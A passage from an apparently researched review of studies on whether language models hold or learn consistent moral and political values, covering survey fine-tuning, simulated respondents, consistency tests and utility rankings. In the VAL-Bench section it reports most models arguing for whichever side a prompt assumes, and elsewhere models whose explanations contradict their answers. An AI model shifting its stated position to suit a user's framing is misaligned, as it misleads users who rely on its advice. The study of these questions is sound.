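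Jo also asked the trained model and the original open questions, including questions about the death penalty and universal healthcare, and saw no noticeable difference between them in 100 replies to each question. Training had brought the model's poll answers closer to the public's but had not visibly changed how it discussed moral and political issues in open-ended replies.

A second model, which Jo trained on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, changed in other ways. It did better on MMLU, but it often left its stories unfinished and told jokes without a punchline. The game-show data caused this loss of creativity, not the training on opinions.

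### Moral questions that were not in the training data

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) reports the most direct test on moral questions. Ziaei trained models on the answers that individual people in 12 countries gave to 15 World Values Survey questions, such as how important God is in their lives and whether divorce can be justified. The six test questions included whether homosexuality can be justified and whether a man can be justified in beating his wife. Each prompt described a real respondent in about 60 words, covering age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and how traditional the person's values were, and the model gave a single answer for that person.

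The most accurate model, a fine-tuned version of the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, gave exactly the right answer in 57.9% of cases, up from 49.7% before fine-tuning. Always giving the most common answer to each question would be right in 52.6% of cases. Giving the most common answer in each person's country would be right in 63.2%, though this figure is somewhat inflated because it comes from the test answers themselves. The model did worse than this even though it had a description of each person.

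Its answers also varied much less than people's. Their standard deviation within a country was on average half the human figure, and for Nigeria it was only 11% of it. Single best guesses always lose some variation, but Ziaei estimates that ideal guesses from the same descriptions would have kept about 31% of the spread in Nigeria.

On whether wife-beating is justifiable, the Tulu model answered "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents, which was right for 79% of them. One would hope for that answer from an assistant, but it predicts Kenyan opinion poorly, since Kenyans' average answer was 3.44 on the ten-point scale. GPT-4o, which had no training on the survey, also gave the same answer for everyone.

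Fine-tuned versions of a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, gave answers to this question that were at least as varied as people's. But only 58 to 63% of their predictions were correct, fewer than if they had always answered "never". They predicted that some people would tolerate wife-beating but mostly picked the wrong people. Matching the amount of disagreement among people is therefore not enough to show that a model can predict who disagrees or explain why.

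The result was more promising for the question on homosexuality, where one of the fine-tuned Qwen models was right in 60.6% of cases, compared with 9.9% before training. People with traditional religious views tend to judge divorce and homosexuality alike, so a model that had learned this outlook from the divorce question should do well here. But the Qwen model could instead have learned that many people choose the lowest number whenever a question asks whether something is justifiable. Ziaei did not test the models with the wrong person's description, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

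The descriptions also contained part of the answer, because their summary of a person's values comes from an index that the World Values Survey calculates from 12 questions, including the one on homosexuality. This probably made little difference, since guessing from both the country and this summary was only 1.7 percentage points more accurate than guessing from the country alone.

### From value ratings to moral judgments

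If a model can learn an outlook from survey answers, training on them should also affect how it judges situations that no survey describes. Nie, Mai and colleagues' *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) tested this with the ten values in Schwartz's theory. They wrote 594 short statements, such as one about setting high standards for oneself, and had three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters rate each one from 1 to 6. To weaken a value, they trained the model to give every statement about it a 1 and to repeat its original ratings for statements about the other nine.

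On new statements about the same value, the ratings fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, while ratings of the other values changed by 0.2 to 0.6. Nie and colleagues then gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a friend a large sum. Someone who values security highly should find the refusal reasonable, so a model with a weakened security value should be more inclined to blame the writer. GPT-4o labelled each post with the value at stake and the verdicts that value would favour, and two people who checked a sample mostly found the labels reasonable.

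The models' verdicts moved in the expected direction for five values: self-direction, achievement, security, benevolence and universalism. The average shift was 5.1 for Falcon 3, 10.6 for Llama 3.1 and 18.5 for Qwen 3. This measure counts probability twice when it moves from one verdict to the opposite one, so a score of 18 could mean that 9 percentage points moved from "not in the wrong" to "in the wrong". Training on questionnaire ratings can affect moral judgments, though usually not enough to reverse them.

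Conformity did not transfer in any of the models, even though its ratings had fallen. Most of the conformity statements described following rules and holding back, whereas those for other values described things to pursue. When Nie and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the conformity statements as active goals, the verdicts shifted slightly in the expected direction. Rewriting the universalism statements in terms of restraint changed Qwen's shift from 14.6 in the expected direction to 11.8 in the opposite direction. If the model had learned to give the value itself less weight, rewording the statements should not have reversed the effect, unless it also changed their meaning.

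The researchers also chose the target ratings themselves rather than taking them from a group of people. The training weakened one value and kept all the others fixed, even those that Schwartz's theory places opposite it, so the models learned to change one priority in isolation rather than to adopt a whole outlook from a group's answers.

Training that changes a model's questionnaire answers may not change its other writing in the same way. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared models' questionnaire answers with the values reflected in the text they were likely to generate. Training the models to follow instructions changed both, but in different ways.

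A model's moral and political answers can also shift after fine-tuning on an unrelated subject. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5 32B on fewer than 100 examples each. One learned to name teams from the American South as its favourites, and the other learned to name teams from coastal states. He expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal, because people associate the regions with those politics. He then had each model answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, nine preregistered questions such as how much it supported gay marriage, abortion or the right to bear arms.

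Both models' answers changed considerably and in much the same way. Both became more supportive of abortion and of the right to bear arms, so neither moved clearly to the left or the right. The original model had put over 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions, and the new models spread theirs more widely. Terry suggests that they may have learned to express opinions, since the original tends to deny having any, or that training may have made them less coherent. When he asked the new models to explain their most extreme answers, the explanations sometimes contradicted the answers.

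Training a second model on the opposite preferences provided a control, much as naming the wrong country in a prompt does. With only the Southern model, Terry could have taken its stronger support for gun rights as evidence of a Southern outlook. Researchers who train a separate model for each group need this kind of comparison because their prompts contain no group name to swap.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

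The evidence so far suggests that much of the improvement from fine-tuning comes from learning how poll answers are usually spread and what people in general think, especially in chat models that start out overconfident. A smaller part comes from learning how groups differ, at least between countries. It is still unclear whether any of that smaller part comes from the model inferring a group's outlook from its answers.

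One obstacle is that models already know a lot about the groups. A model that has read about Republicans can predict their views on a new topic without having learned anything from their survey answers. Researchers could avoid this by replacing each group's name with a code such as "group K", so that the training answers are the model's only source of information about the group. They could then train the same model on three versions of the data:

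| Training data | What the model can learn |
|---|---|
| Each question paired with another question's answers | How poll answers are usually spread |
| Real answers, with the codes shuffled anew for each question | The usual spread, and what people in general think |
| Real answers, with the same code for a group throughout | Both of these, and how each group differs from the others |

The test questions should come from a topic absent from the training data, and the score should measure only how well the model predicts a group's difference from the average of all groups. If 70% of group K would allow a practice and the average is 50%, the model has to predict the 20-point difference. A model that predicts 50% for every group would get no credit, however good its alignment. Only the third version of the data gives a model any basis for doing better than chance.

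Even if the model predicted the new answers correctly, it might have recognised from the training answers that group K consists of Republicans and relied on what it had learned about Republicans in earlier training. Researchers could make this harder by forming groups that don't correspond to familiar labels. For example, they could put people who reject both abortion and the death penalty in one group and people who reject abortion but accept the death penalty in another, then test the model's predictions about euthanasia. Respondents to the World Values Survey are asked about all three. If many people in the first group believe that nobody may end a human life, that group should reject euthanasia more often than the second, and a model that had learned this principle would predict the difference. It should also do better than a rule that copies each group's answer to the most similar training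 question, which here would probably be the one on abortion.

Even this experiment could only test for what can be learned from the training answers. If a group has an absolute objection that never came up in training, such as the one to destroying embryos, a failed prediction would reflect a gap in the questionnaire. The researchers would have to add questions whose answers depend on the objection before they could attribute the failure to the model.

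## Training a model to answer a whole questionnaire as one person

Fine-tuning a model on one question at a time can bring its answer frequencies closer to a group's, but it doesn't simulate individual respondents, because nothing links the model's answer about religion to its answer about obedience. Huang and colleagues therefore train on each person's complete set of answers. Their method, FullRespondent-LLM (FR-LLM), fine-tunes one model on how often people choose each answer and another on which answers come from the same person, then combines the two models.

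### How FR-LLM builds a respondent

The frequency model takes a short profile of a person (country, gender, age, education and type of place in the European data) and a single question, and learns to predict that person's answer. Averaging its predictions over all the profiles in a group, such as young women in one country, gives the expected share of the group that chooses each answer.

The respondent model sees the same profile together with the person's answers to earlier questions. Its probability for a complete questionnaire is a product,

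P(y₁, y₂, y₃) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂),

and so on for longer ones. During training the earlier answers are real. When the model simulates a respondent, it builds on the answers it has already generated. Huang and colleagues shuffle the order of the questions throughout and generate 16 candidate questionnaires for each profile.

The candidates tend to combine answers realistically but get the frequencies somewhat wrong. Correcting individual answers would break up the combinations, so FR-LLM changes how often it uses each whole questionnaire:

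new share of y = old share of y × w₁(y₁) × w₂(y₂) × … × w_m(y_m).

Each weight depends on the answer to just one question. This weighting changes the candidates' joint distribution (measured by KL divergence) less than any other way of reaching the required frequencies.

Suppose a questionnaire has two yes-or-no questions, one about whether following rules is important and one about whether tradition is important. In a made-up group, 40% of the candidates say yes to rules and 50% to tradition, but the frequency model predicts 60% for rules and 50% for tradition.

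| | Both | Rules only | Tradition only | Neither | Rules, total | Tradition, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 30% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Weight | 1.33 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | | |
| After reweighting | 40% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| Independent answers | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 50% |

The weights are 2 for yes and 0.75 for no on rules, and 0.67 for yes and 1 for no on tradition. Each questionnaire's weight is the product of the weights for its two answers, so one with two yeses gets 2 × 0.67, or about 1.33. Tradition needs weights even though its total was already right, because people who care about rules also tend to care about tradition, and using more of their questionnaires raises both totals. A computer finds the weights by correcting one question at a time. Scaling the candidates to 60% on rules raises tradition to 58.3%, and scaling tradition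 back to 50% lowers rules to 56.6%. Repeating the two corrections brings both totals to their targets.

Reweighting preserves the link between the answers. Before reweighting, the odds of caring about tradition are 30 to 10 among candidates who care about rules and 20 to 40 among the others. The odds ratio is therefore 6, whereas it would be 1 if the answers were independent. After reweighting, the odds are 40 to 20 and 10 to 30, so the ratio is still 6.

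That also means reweighting can't correct a wrong link. If the true odds ratio were 12, FR-LLM would still produce 6. Huang and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the remaining error is the sum of the error from wrong links and the error from wrong frequencies. If the frequency model is far enough off, reweighting makes the respondents less accurate. The candidates must also include the combinations that the correction needs. The largest remaining error in any frequency fell from about 20 percentage points with one candidate per profile to 0.1 with 16.

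### Accurate frequencies or consistent respondents

Huang and colleagues tested the method on the European Social Survey's 21 questions about Schwartz's ten values. Each question describes a person, and respondents rate on a six-point scale how much that person is like them. Two or three questions measure each value, so someone who identifies with one description of a tradition-minded person should usually identify with the other.

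Cronbach's alpha measures this kind of consistency. For r questions,

α = r/(r − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances / variance of the total score).

When people's answers to different questions are positively correlated, their total scores vary more than they would if the answers were uncorrelated. Take two questions with a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the total is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3, so alpha is 2 × (1 − 2/3) = 0.67. If the answers are uncorrelated, the variance of the total is 2 and alpha is 0. Each question's answer distribution is enough to calculate its variance, but calculating the variance of the total requires knowing which answers came from the same person.

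The researchers trained the models on 28,268 people's answers to nine questions about universalism, security, achievement and hedonism. They then had the models answer 12 questions about the other six values. The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's errors for the countries used in training. The last three columns give Jensen-Shannon divergences for single answers, for combinations of answers to all the questions about one value, and for combinations of answers to all the questions about two values.

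| | Alpha | Frequencies | Combinations, one value | Combinations, two values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.507 | 0.075 | 0.124 | 0.247 |
| Single-question training | 0.363 | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.099 |
| Sequential training | 0.084 | 0.044 | 0.047 | 0.110 |
| FR-LLM | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.059 |

Single-question training got the frequencies about right but left a large error in alpha, 0.363. If people's answers to two questions correlate at 0.5, an error of that size could mean that the simulated answers correlate at only 0.18. Sequential training, in which a model answers the questions in a fixed order and sees its earlier answers, brought alpha much closer to people's, but its frequencies were nearly twice as far off. Because of these wrong frequencies, its combinations of answers were less accurate than those from single-question training, despite the better alpha.

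FR-LLM had the lowest errors in alpha and in one-value combinations in all 12 main comparisons, which covered two surveys, two models and three kinds of test. Its error in alpha is still larger than the 0.007 difference expected between two random samples of real people. It is also still sensitive to how the options appear. In a small trial, reversing the option labels moved FR-LLM's answer distributions by 0.112, more than four times their distance from the human distributions.

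### Values absent from the training data

The six new values matter most for the question of moral frameworks, because FR-LLM's training data included no answers about tradition, conformity or benevolence. Its simulated people still gave fairly consistent answers about each value. When both the values and the countries were new, Qwen's error in alpha was again 0.078, compared with 0.378 for single-question training.

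In another check, Huang and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict one answer from a person's other answers and demographic traits. When trained on FR-LLM's artificial questionnaires, this model gave real people's actual answers a typical probability of 24.1%, compared with 24.4% when trained on real questionnaires and 16.7% for guessing among six options. The artificial questionnaires evidently contain much of the information in the real ones, but it is hard to know how much of it lies in the links between answers without the same check on single-question training.

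Schwartz's theory is mainly about how values relate to one another, and consistency within a value is only a small part of it. The two-value combinations come closer to testing these relationships. FR-LLM's error on them was 40% lower than that of single-question training in familiar countries and 23% lower in new ones. But a combination for tradition and self-direction, for example, also includes the link between the two tradition questions, so FR-LLM could have improved on this measure without learning how tradition relates to self-direction.

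A model can also make answers consistent by learning how people use a rating scale. Some respondents say that nearly every description is like them, which makes all their answers correlate. FR-LLM learned from raw ratings, without the usual correction for each person's average. The second survey asked teachers how confident they were in 12 classroom tasks, and FR-LLM trained on eight of the questions. On the other four, Qwen's error in alpha was just 0.008. A model could do that well by learning that some teachers rate themselves highly on everything.

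The profiles contributed little to the consistency. Removing them raised FR-LLM's error in alpha on the new values only from 0.078 to 0.102, so most of the consistency came from the generated answers. Training on 1,000 people instead of 28,268 gave an error of 0.066, although on a smaller test sample. The model may already have encoded much of the information about which descriptions suit the same person, with training on the questionnaires mainly teaching it to apply that information.

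### Predictions that don't describe one population

Many researchers have no linked questionnaires to train on, so they ask an existing model for one probability at a time. These probabilities may be inconsistent, meaning that no population could match them all. For example, a model might predict that 50% of people have credit-card debt and that 40% of those people have a car loan, which implies that 20% have both. It might also predict that 40% of all people have a car loan and that 60% of those people have credit-card debt, which implies that 24% have both.

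Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, tested this on Jev, a commercial model from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability for each answer option. They used 20 two-option questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, for which they had people's linked answers. In three cases they started with the real shares for question A and had Jev complete questions B and C. Under separate completion, Jev predicts both from A alone:

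P(a, b, c) = P(a) × P(b | a) × P(c | a).

Sequential completion also conditions on the generated answer to question B, so the last factor becomes P(c | a, b). Wu and Xiao avoided sampling noise by calculating the share of every combination of answers instead of drawing individual respondents.

One case concerned race in America: whether people more often overlook discrimination or see it where it doesn't exist, whether race relations are good, and whether improving them requires focusing on groups' unique experiences or on what they have in common. With separate completion, 23.1% of the simulated population would have had to change their answers to match the survey. Adding the generated answer about race relations raised this share to 30.7%. Generating the last two answers in the opposite order gave 24.2%.

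The populations from the two orders differed by 11.9%, so whatever the real population is, at least one of them must be about 6% or more away from it. To calculate this, a researcher needs people's answers to question A, but not to B and C. Agreement between orders doesn't prove accuracy, since separate completion gives the same result in either order by construction and was still 23.1% off. FR-LLM mixes many orders to avoid depending on one, but a mixture of conflicting predictions can also be wrong.

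A method can reduce overall error while making the estimate a researcher cares about less accurate. In the survey, 28.0% of people had both credit-card debt and a car loan. Sequential completion reduced the total error for the three financial questions from 15.3% to 13.5%, but moved the simulated share with both debts further from the survey figure, from 16.9% to 16.1%.

Jev's worst prediction involved moral outlook. Wu and Xiao told it a person's sex and whether the person had said that "traditional values" described them well. They then asked whether this person would say that men and women are basically similar in what they are good at in the workplace. The table shows the share of people who would say this.

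| | Has traditional values | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Men, survey | 56.3% | 78.0% |
| Men, Jev | 16.0% | 80.7% |
| Women, survey | 62.4% | 72.7% |
| Women, Jev | 19.7% | 84.7% |

Jev correctly predicted that people with traditional values see more difference between the sexes, but it greatly overestimated the strength of the link. Its predictions were more accurate when it was given only the person's sex. Specifying that the answers dated from 2017 didn't solve the problem. Perhaps many respondents had family life or good manners in mind when they called themselves traditional.

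Other links came out too weak, and some came out about right, such as the link between views of the economic system and views of labour unions. Wu and Xiao chose the questions themselves, partly in response to earlier results, and tested only one version of one model, so the study doesn't show how common such errors are.

### Simulations built from interviews

FR-LLM generates fictional respondents who resemble a population, whereas Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated specific real people in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they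 repeated everything except the interview.

The researchers collected the data in 2024 and have since rerun the simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. For each participant, the model read a transcript of about 6,500 words and predicted the person's survey answers. Other versions received only demographic traits, or the person's answers to the survey's other questions. In the last column of the table, 0% is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, and 100% matches people's own consistency.

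| | Correct answers | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographic traits | 60.4% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers. On that scale, the interview-based simulations look 87% accurate, but always choosing the most common answer scores 75% without any information about the person. The interview-based simulations are still much better than those based on demographic traits. A simulation based on demographics matched one given no information about the person more often (75%) than it matched the person (61%). A simulation based on interviews and survey answers matched the person more often (73%) than it matched the one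 given no information (64%).

The interviews helped partly because they contained answers to survey questions. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but the transcripts still stated the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave reason to infer the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Interviews were more useful than survey answers for questions about work, religion and well-being, and less useful for questions about attitudes. Deleting a random 80% of each interview reduced accuracy only to 67.1%.

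Giving the simulations more information about each person also made their answers less strongly correlated with one another. The average strength of the correlation between two answers fell from 0.36 with demographic traits to 0.21 with interviews and survey answers, still above the 0.12 among the real participants. Short descriptions that participants wrote of themselves produced even weaker correlations, but Park and colleagues attribute this to noise, since those simulations were also the least accurate about individuals.

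Training on other participants' answers to the same questions helped further. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, reached 75.2% after fine-tuning on interviews and survey answers, but only 62.2% after fine-tuning on demographic traits. Decision trees, a statistical method that doesn't use the wording of the questions, reached 72.6% from demographics and other survey answers. This matched Claude's best result, though Claude had no access to other people's answers to the questions it was predicting.

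### Better statistics or a framework

A method such as the Gaussian copula, which needs a table of correlations, can't handle a question that nobody has answered. FR-LLM can, because it works from the wording. It must therefore have some way of judging which new answers go together, and in that sense it offers more than a record of people's positions. The results don't settle what that way is. Suppose someone rates following rules as very important. Three rules that the model might have learned lead to different predictions:

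| What the model learned | Another statement about rules | Being modest | Making one's own decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar statements get similar answers | Higher | No change | No change |
| Some people agree with everything | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Schwartz's circle of values | Higher | Higher | Lower |

Schwartz counts modesty as part of tradition, which is next to conformity, and making one's own decisions as part of self-direction, which is on the opposite side. Alpha tests only predictions like those in the first column, where all three rules agree. Researchers could test the other predictions by changing one answer in the questionnaire they give the respondent model and recording how its remaining predictions change. Huang and colleagues report averages over pairs of values, which don't distinguish neighbouring values from opposite ones. Their checks on habits such as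 choosing extreme answers, or giving the same answer throughout, had mixed results.

Passing such a test would show that a model had learned how people's values are related, but not that it had a moral framework. Applying a principle strictly can make predictions worse, as with embryos and IVF. A model that strictly applied traditional ideas about men and women might make much the same predictions as Jev, but most of the people who called themselves traditional answered differently.

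One could object that this sets the bar too high. If people's own frameworks are loose patterns of sympathies and habits, a model that reproduces the pattern, and extends it to new questions as they would, may have captured all there is. Park and colleagues' economic games test how far such a pattern extends by asking participants to decide how much to share, whom to trust and whether to cooperate. Participants' choices were stable, with a correlation of 0.90 after two weeks, but interviews and survey answers didn't improve the predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with both and 0.27 with demographic traits alone, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice every time.

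Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show what values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. The model may also contribute to the error, because its simulated players came closer than real people to maximising their earnings, regardless of how much information it had about the people it was simulating. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.24, but mostly by making the model predict the same choice for nearly everyone.

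## Whether a single model's values are consistent across questions

FR-LLM and the interview-based simulations answer as somebody else. A model with no persona in its prompt also answers moral questions, and its answers might come from something like a moral framework of its own. That would require some consistency, because a model that approves of euthanasia under one wording and condemns it under another can hardly be applying a principle. Researchers have tested four kinds of consistency:

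| Consistency | Example | What a consistent model does |
|---|---|---|
| Under paraphrase | Is euthanasia morally acceptable? Do you find euthanasia morally acceptable? | Gives the same answer |
| Across related questions | Is euthanasia morally acceptable? Should it be legal? | Usually takes the same side |
| Between opposed framings | Explain why sweatshops harm workers. Explain why sweatshops help poor countries. | Defends the same position both times |
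| Logical | This practice does serious harm. What does serious harm should be banned. | Accepts the ban if it accepts both statements |

Different answers to related questions can be consistent, since someone can think euthanasia is wrong and still want it to be legal. But it is contradictory to accept two statements about harm that together imply a ban and then reject the ban. Majority votes can produce the same kind of contradiction, which is known as the discursive dilemma.

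### Rewording and related questions

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, compared each model's answers across paraphrases, related questions, up to four languages, and multiple-choice and open-ended formats. The models included Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4o. The study used about 760 questions on 180 topics, from euthanasia to Thanksgiving, or about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics counting every paraphrase and translation. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and the researchers checked them.

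To score a set of answers, they find the distribution that lies in the middle of them and calculate how far the answers are from it on average, using a version of the Jensen-Shannon measure. If a model can only support or oppose something, the score runs from 0, when it gives the same distribution every time, to about 0.46, when it fully supports it in half of its answers and fully opposes it in the other half. For comparison, 165 people answered questions on controversial American topics. Of these, 84 answered related questions and 81 answered paraphrases. The scores for related questions were as follows, with higher scores meaning less consistency:

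| | Average | Least consistent topic | Most consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B, post-trained | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

Moore and colleagues conclude that large models are relatively consistent, at least as consistent as people. Both the people and the post-trained models in the study were consistent about women's rights but inconsistent about euthanasia.

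The comparison somewhat favors the models, because each person had to choose one side while a model could divide its probability between them. A person who supports euthanasia in one answer and opposes it in the next scores 0.46. A model that goes from 60% support to 40% has also changed sides, but it scores only about 0.07. A model that gives 50% to each side on every question scores a perfect 0 without taking any position. This may be why the base models scored as the most consistent, since other researchers have found that base models often assign nearly equal probabilities to the answer letters.

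The models were also more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones, but the wording of the questions may partly explain this. "Yes" meant support in 94% of the questions on uncontroversial American topics, compared with 65% for controversial topics. A model that always said yes would therefore have looked far more consistent on the uncontroversial ones.

*Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) set a stricter test and reached a less favourable conclusion. It used 239 policy statements from voting advice applications, which show voters in seven European countries which parties share their opinions. The six post-trained models ranged from Mistral 7B to Llama 2 70B and included GPT-3.5. To pass, a model had to give the same answer to three paraphrases of a statement and when the answer labels were swapped. It also had to give the opposite answer when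 the statement was negated and when its meaning was reversed without the word "not". Each model answered each prompt 30 times, and roughly 22 of the 30 answers had to fall on the same side to count as a clear leaning.

Kappa measures agreement between answers. It is 1 for identical answers, around 0 for chance and negative when the answers tend to be opposite. Llama 2 70B reached 0.89 on paraphrases, about the same as six students who answered a sample of the statements (0.90). On negated statements, where kappa should be strongly negative, the model reached only −0.36, compared with −0.69 for the students, so it was much more likely than they were to give the same answer to a statement and its negation.

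Ceron and colleagues then looked at the political content of the answers that had passed every test. All the models agreed most with left-wing parties. Most medium-sized and large models favoured environmental protection, the welfare state and a liberal society. But the larger ones also favoured law and order, which is usually a priority of the right, and took no clear side on migration. The researchers conclude that the models have political biases on particular policies but no consistent worldview.

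Much of the difference between the two studies comes from how they measure consistency. Their findings on paraphrases largely agree, at least for large models. Moore and colleagues limit their favourable conclusion to models with at least 34 billion parameters, and Ceron and colleagues found that reliability generally increased with size. The studies differ on base models, which Ceron and colleagues excluded because those models gave no reliable answers. A model that always puts 52% of its probability on "support" is almost perfectly consistent by Moore and colleagues' measure, but it fails a test that requires a clear leaning. Moore and colleagues also did not test negation separately, where Ceron and colleagues found the largest gap between models and people.

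The studies also differ in scope. Moore and colleagues' related questions stay within a narrow topic such as euthanasia, whereas a worldview in Ceron and colleagues' sense connects many policies. A model can be consistent about euthanasia, welfare and policing separately without agreeing with any one party on all three. Supporting both generous welfare and strict policing does not show that a model lacks a framework, because many people combine left-wing and right-wing positions, as Baldassarri and Goldberg's "alternatives" do. The lack of a clear stance on migration is better evidence of inconsistency, because the migration statements all concern one policy area.

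Neither study covers current models, which may handle negation better. Moore and colleagues also tried to influence answers by adding the name of one of Schwartz's values to questions from his questionnaire. They expected each value to matter most for the questions that measure it, but unrelated values had more influence than the relevant one. Consistency therefore doesn't show that a model's answers are organised around values like Schwartz's.

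### Arguing for both sides

A neutral question leaves a model free to choose a side, but users often ask for help with a position they have already taken. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tests whether models keep to one position when prompts assume opposite ones. The researchers used a language model to extract about 115,000 pairs of opposing prompts from Wikipedia sections with headings such as "Criticism". In one pair, the first prompt asks the model to explain why it believes sweatshops are bad for workers, and the second asks why it believes they are a necessary part of economic development. A consistent model might condemn sweatshops both times, or defend them both times.

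Another language model rates how well the two replies agree, from −2 for complete disagreement to 2 for complete agreement. If the model refuses one prompt, the pair gets 0, and if it refuses both, the pair gets 2. The final score is

100 × (average rating + 2) / 4.

A model that contradicted itself every time would get 0. Some of the results were:

| | Score | Refused one prompt | Refused both |
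|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.8 | 30.4% | 15.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 42.9 | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.6 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Air, base | 7.4 | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The rating model gave only about 82 to replies that the researchers had designed to agree completely, so the differences are larger than they look. Most models argued for whichever side the prompt named. Reasoning before answering raised Qwen3 235B's score to 57.4 but did not change Claude Sonnet 4's.

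A model that refused every prompt would score 100 without expressing any values, and Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the variation between models to refusals. But refusals explain little of Claude's lead. Excluding any pair with a refusal, Claude 3.5 Haiku would score about 71 and Claude Sonnet 4 about 69. Claude Sonnet 4 also said in 24% of its replies that it lacked the information to answer. Even if every pair in which it said this both times counted as complete agreement, its other pairs without refusals would still average about 63.

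A low score is harder to interpret. The prompts ask a model to explain why it believes something, so it may treat them as a writing task and make the best case for each side. Lawyers and student debaters do the same without lacking convictions. Moore and colleagues found GPT-4o relatively consistent when they asked neutral questions, so its score of 24.6 may reflect its willingness to follow instructions more than its values. The result still matters to users who want to know what the model would advise, since the advice depends on how they phrase the question.

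### Rankings from forced trade-offs

A model can call every value important if it is asked about them one at a time. Researchers can prevent this by making it choose between options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer. The outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact.

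They then tested whether a utility function could describe the choices. Such a function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the model prefers. Since models don't always make the same choice, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of preferring x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal bell curve. Suppose the average utilities are 1.0 and 0.2 and both variances are 0.32. The difference of 0.8 divided by √0.64 is 1, so the model should choose x in about 84% of cases.

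A model's preferences form a cycle if it prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, and no utility function can fit them. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form cycles, because two of the eight possible combinations of choices are cycles. Mazeika and colleagues found that fewer than 1% did in the largest models. Larger models' choices also fitted a utility function better. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity, more accurately for larger models. They conclude that the models have value systems and do not just repeat opinions from their training data.

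The orderly choices are a real finding, but the method may make them look more meaningful than they are. The prompt allowed only "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always answers "A" appears indifferent between the outcomes. A forced choice can also turn indifference into a preference. This could affect Mazeika and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, which also comes from forced choices. Khan and colleagues warn more generally that narrow experiments and selective use of evidence can give an incomplete picture of a model's cultural leanings.

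Avoiding cycles in preferences also doesn't require a moral framework. A model that always preferred the outcome that came first alphabetically would never produce a cycle, and a utility function would fit its choices perfectly. The models' rankings evidently depend more on what the outcomes mean, but many of the choices, such as ranking a fall in poverty above an asteroid impact, require only a rough sense of good and bad news. A utility function describes what a model prefers but not why, which could be concern for suffering, respect for rights or familiarity with what people usually say.

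*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on harder trade-offs. Thirty-five people from 22 countries sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns, from lowest to highest priority. Each column had a fixed number of places, with only eight in the top one, so nobody could give everything high priority. The researchers identified three shared viewpoints, which they call Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty & Accountability. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then ranked the same statements ten times at each of two temperatures.

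To compare how people and models organise values, Zheng and colleagues drew a map of the statements for each. The similarity between the distances on the human map and on a model's map never exceeded 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match, and was often close to 0. But the human map is based on differences between three viewpoints, while a model's map is based on differences between its own repeated rankings, so much of the model's map may be noise. The researchers couldn't draw maps for two Qwen models, the most consistent of the twelve models, because those two gave the same ranking every time.

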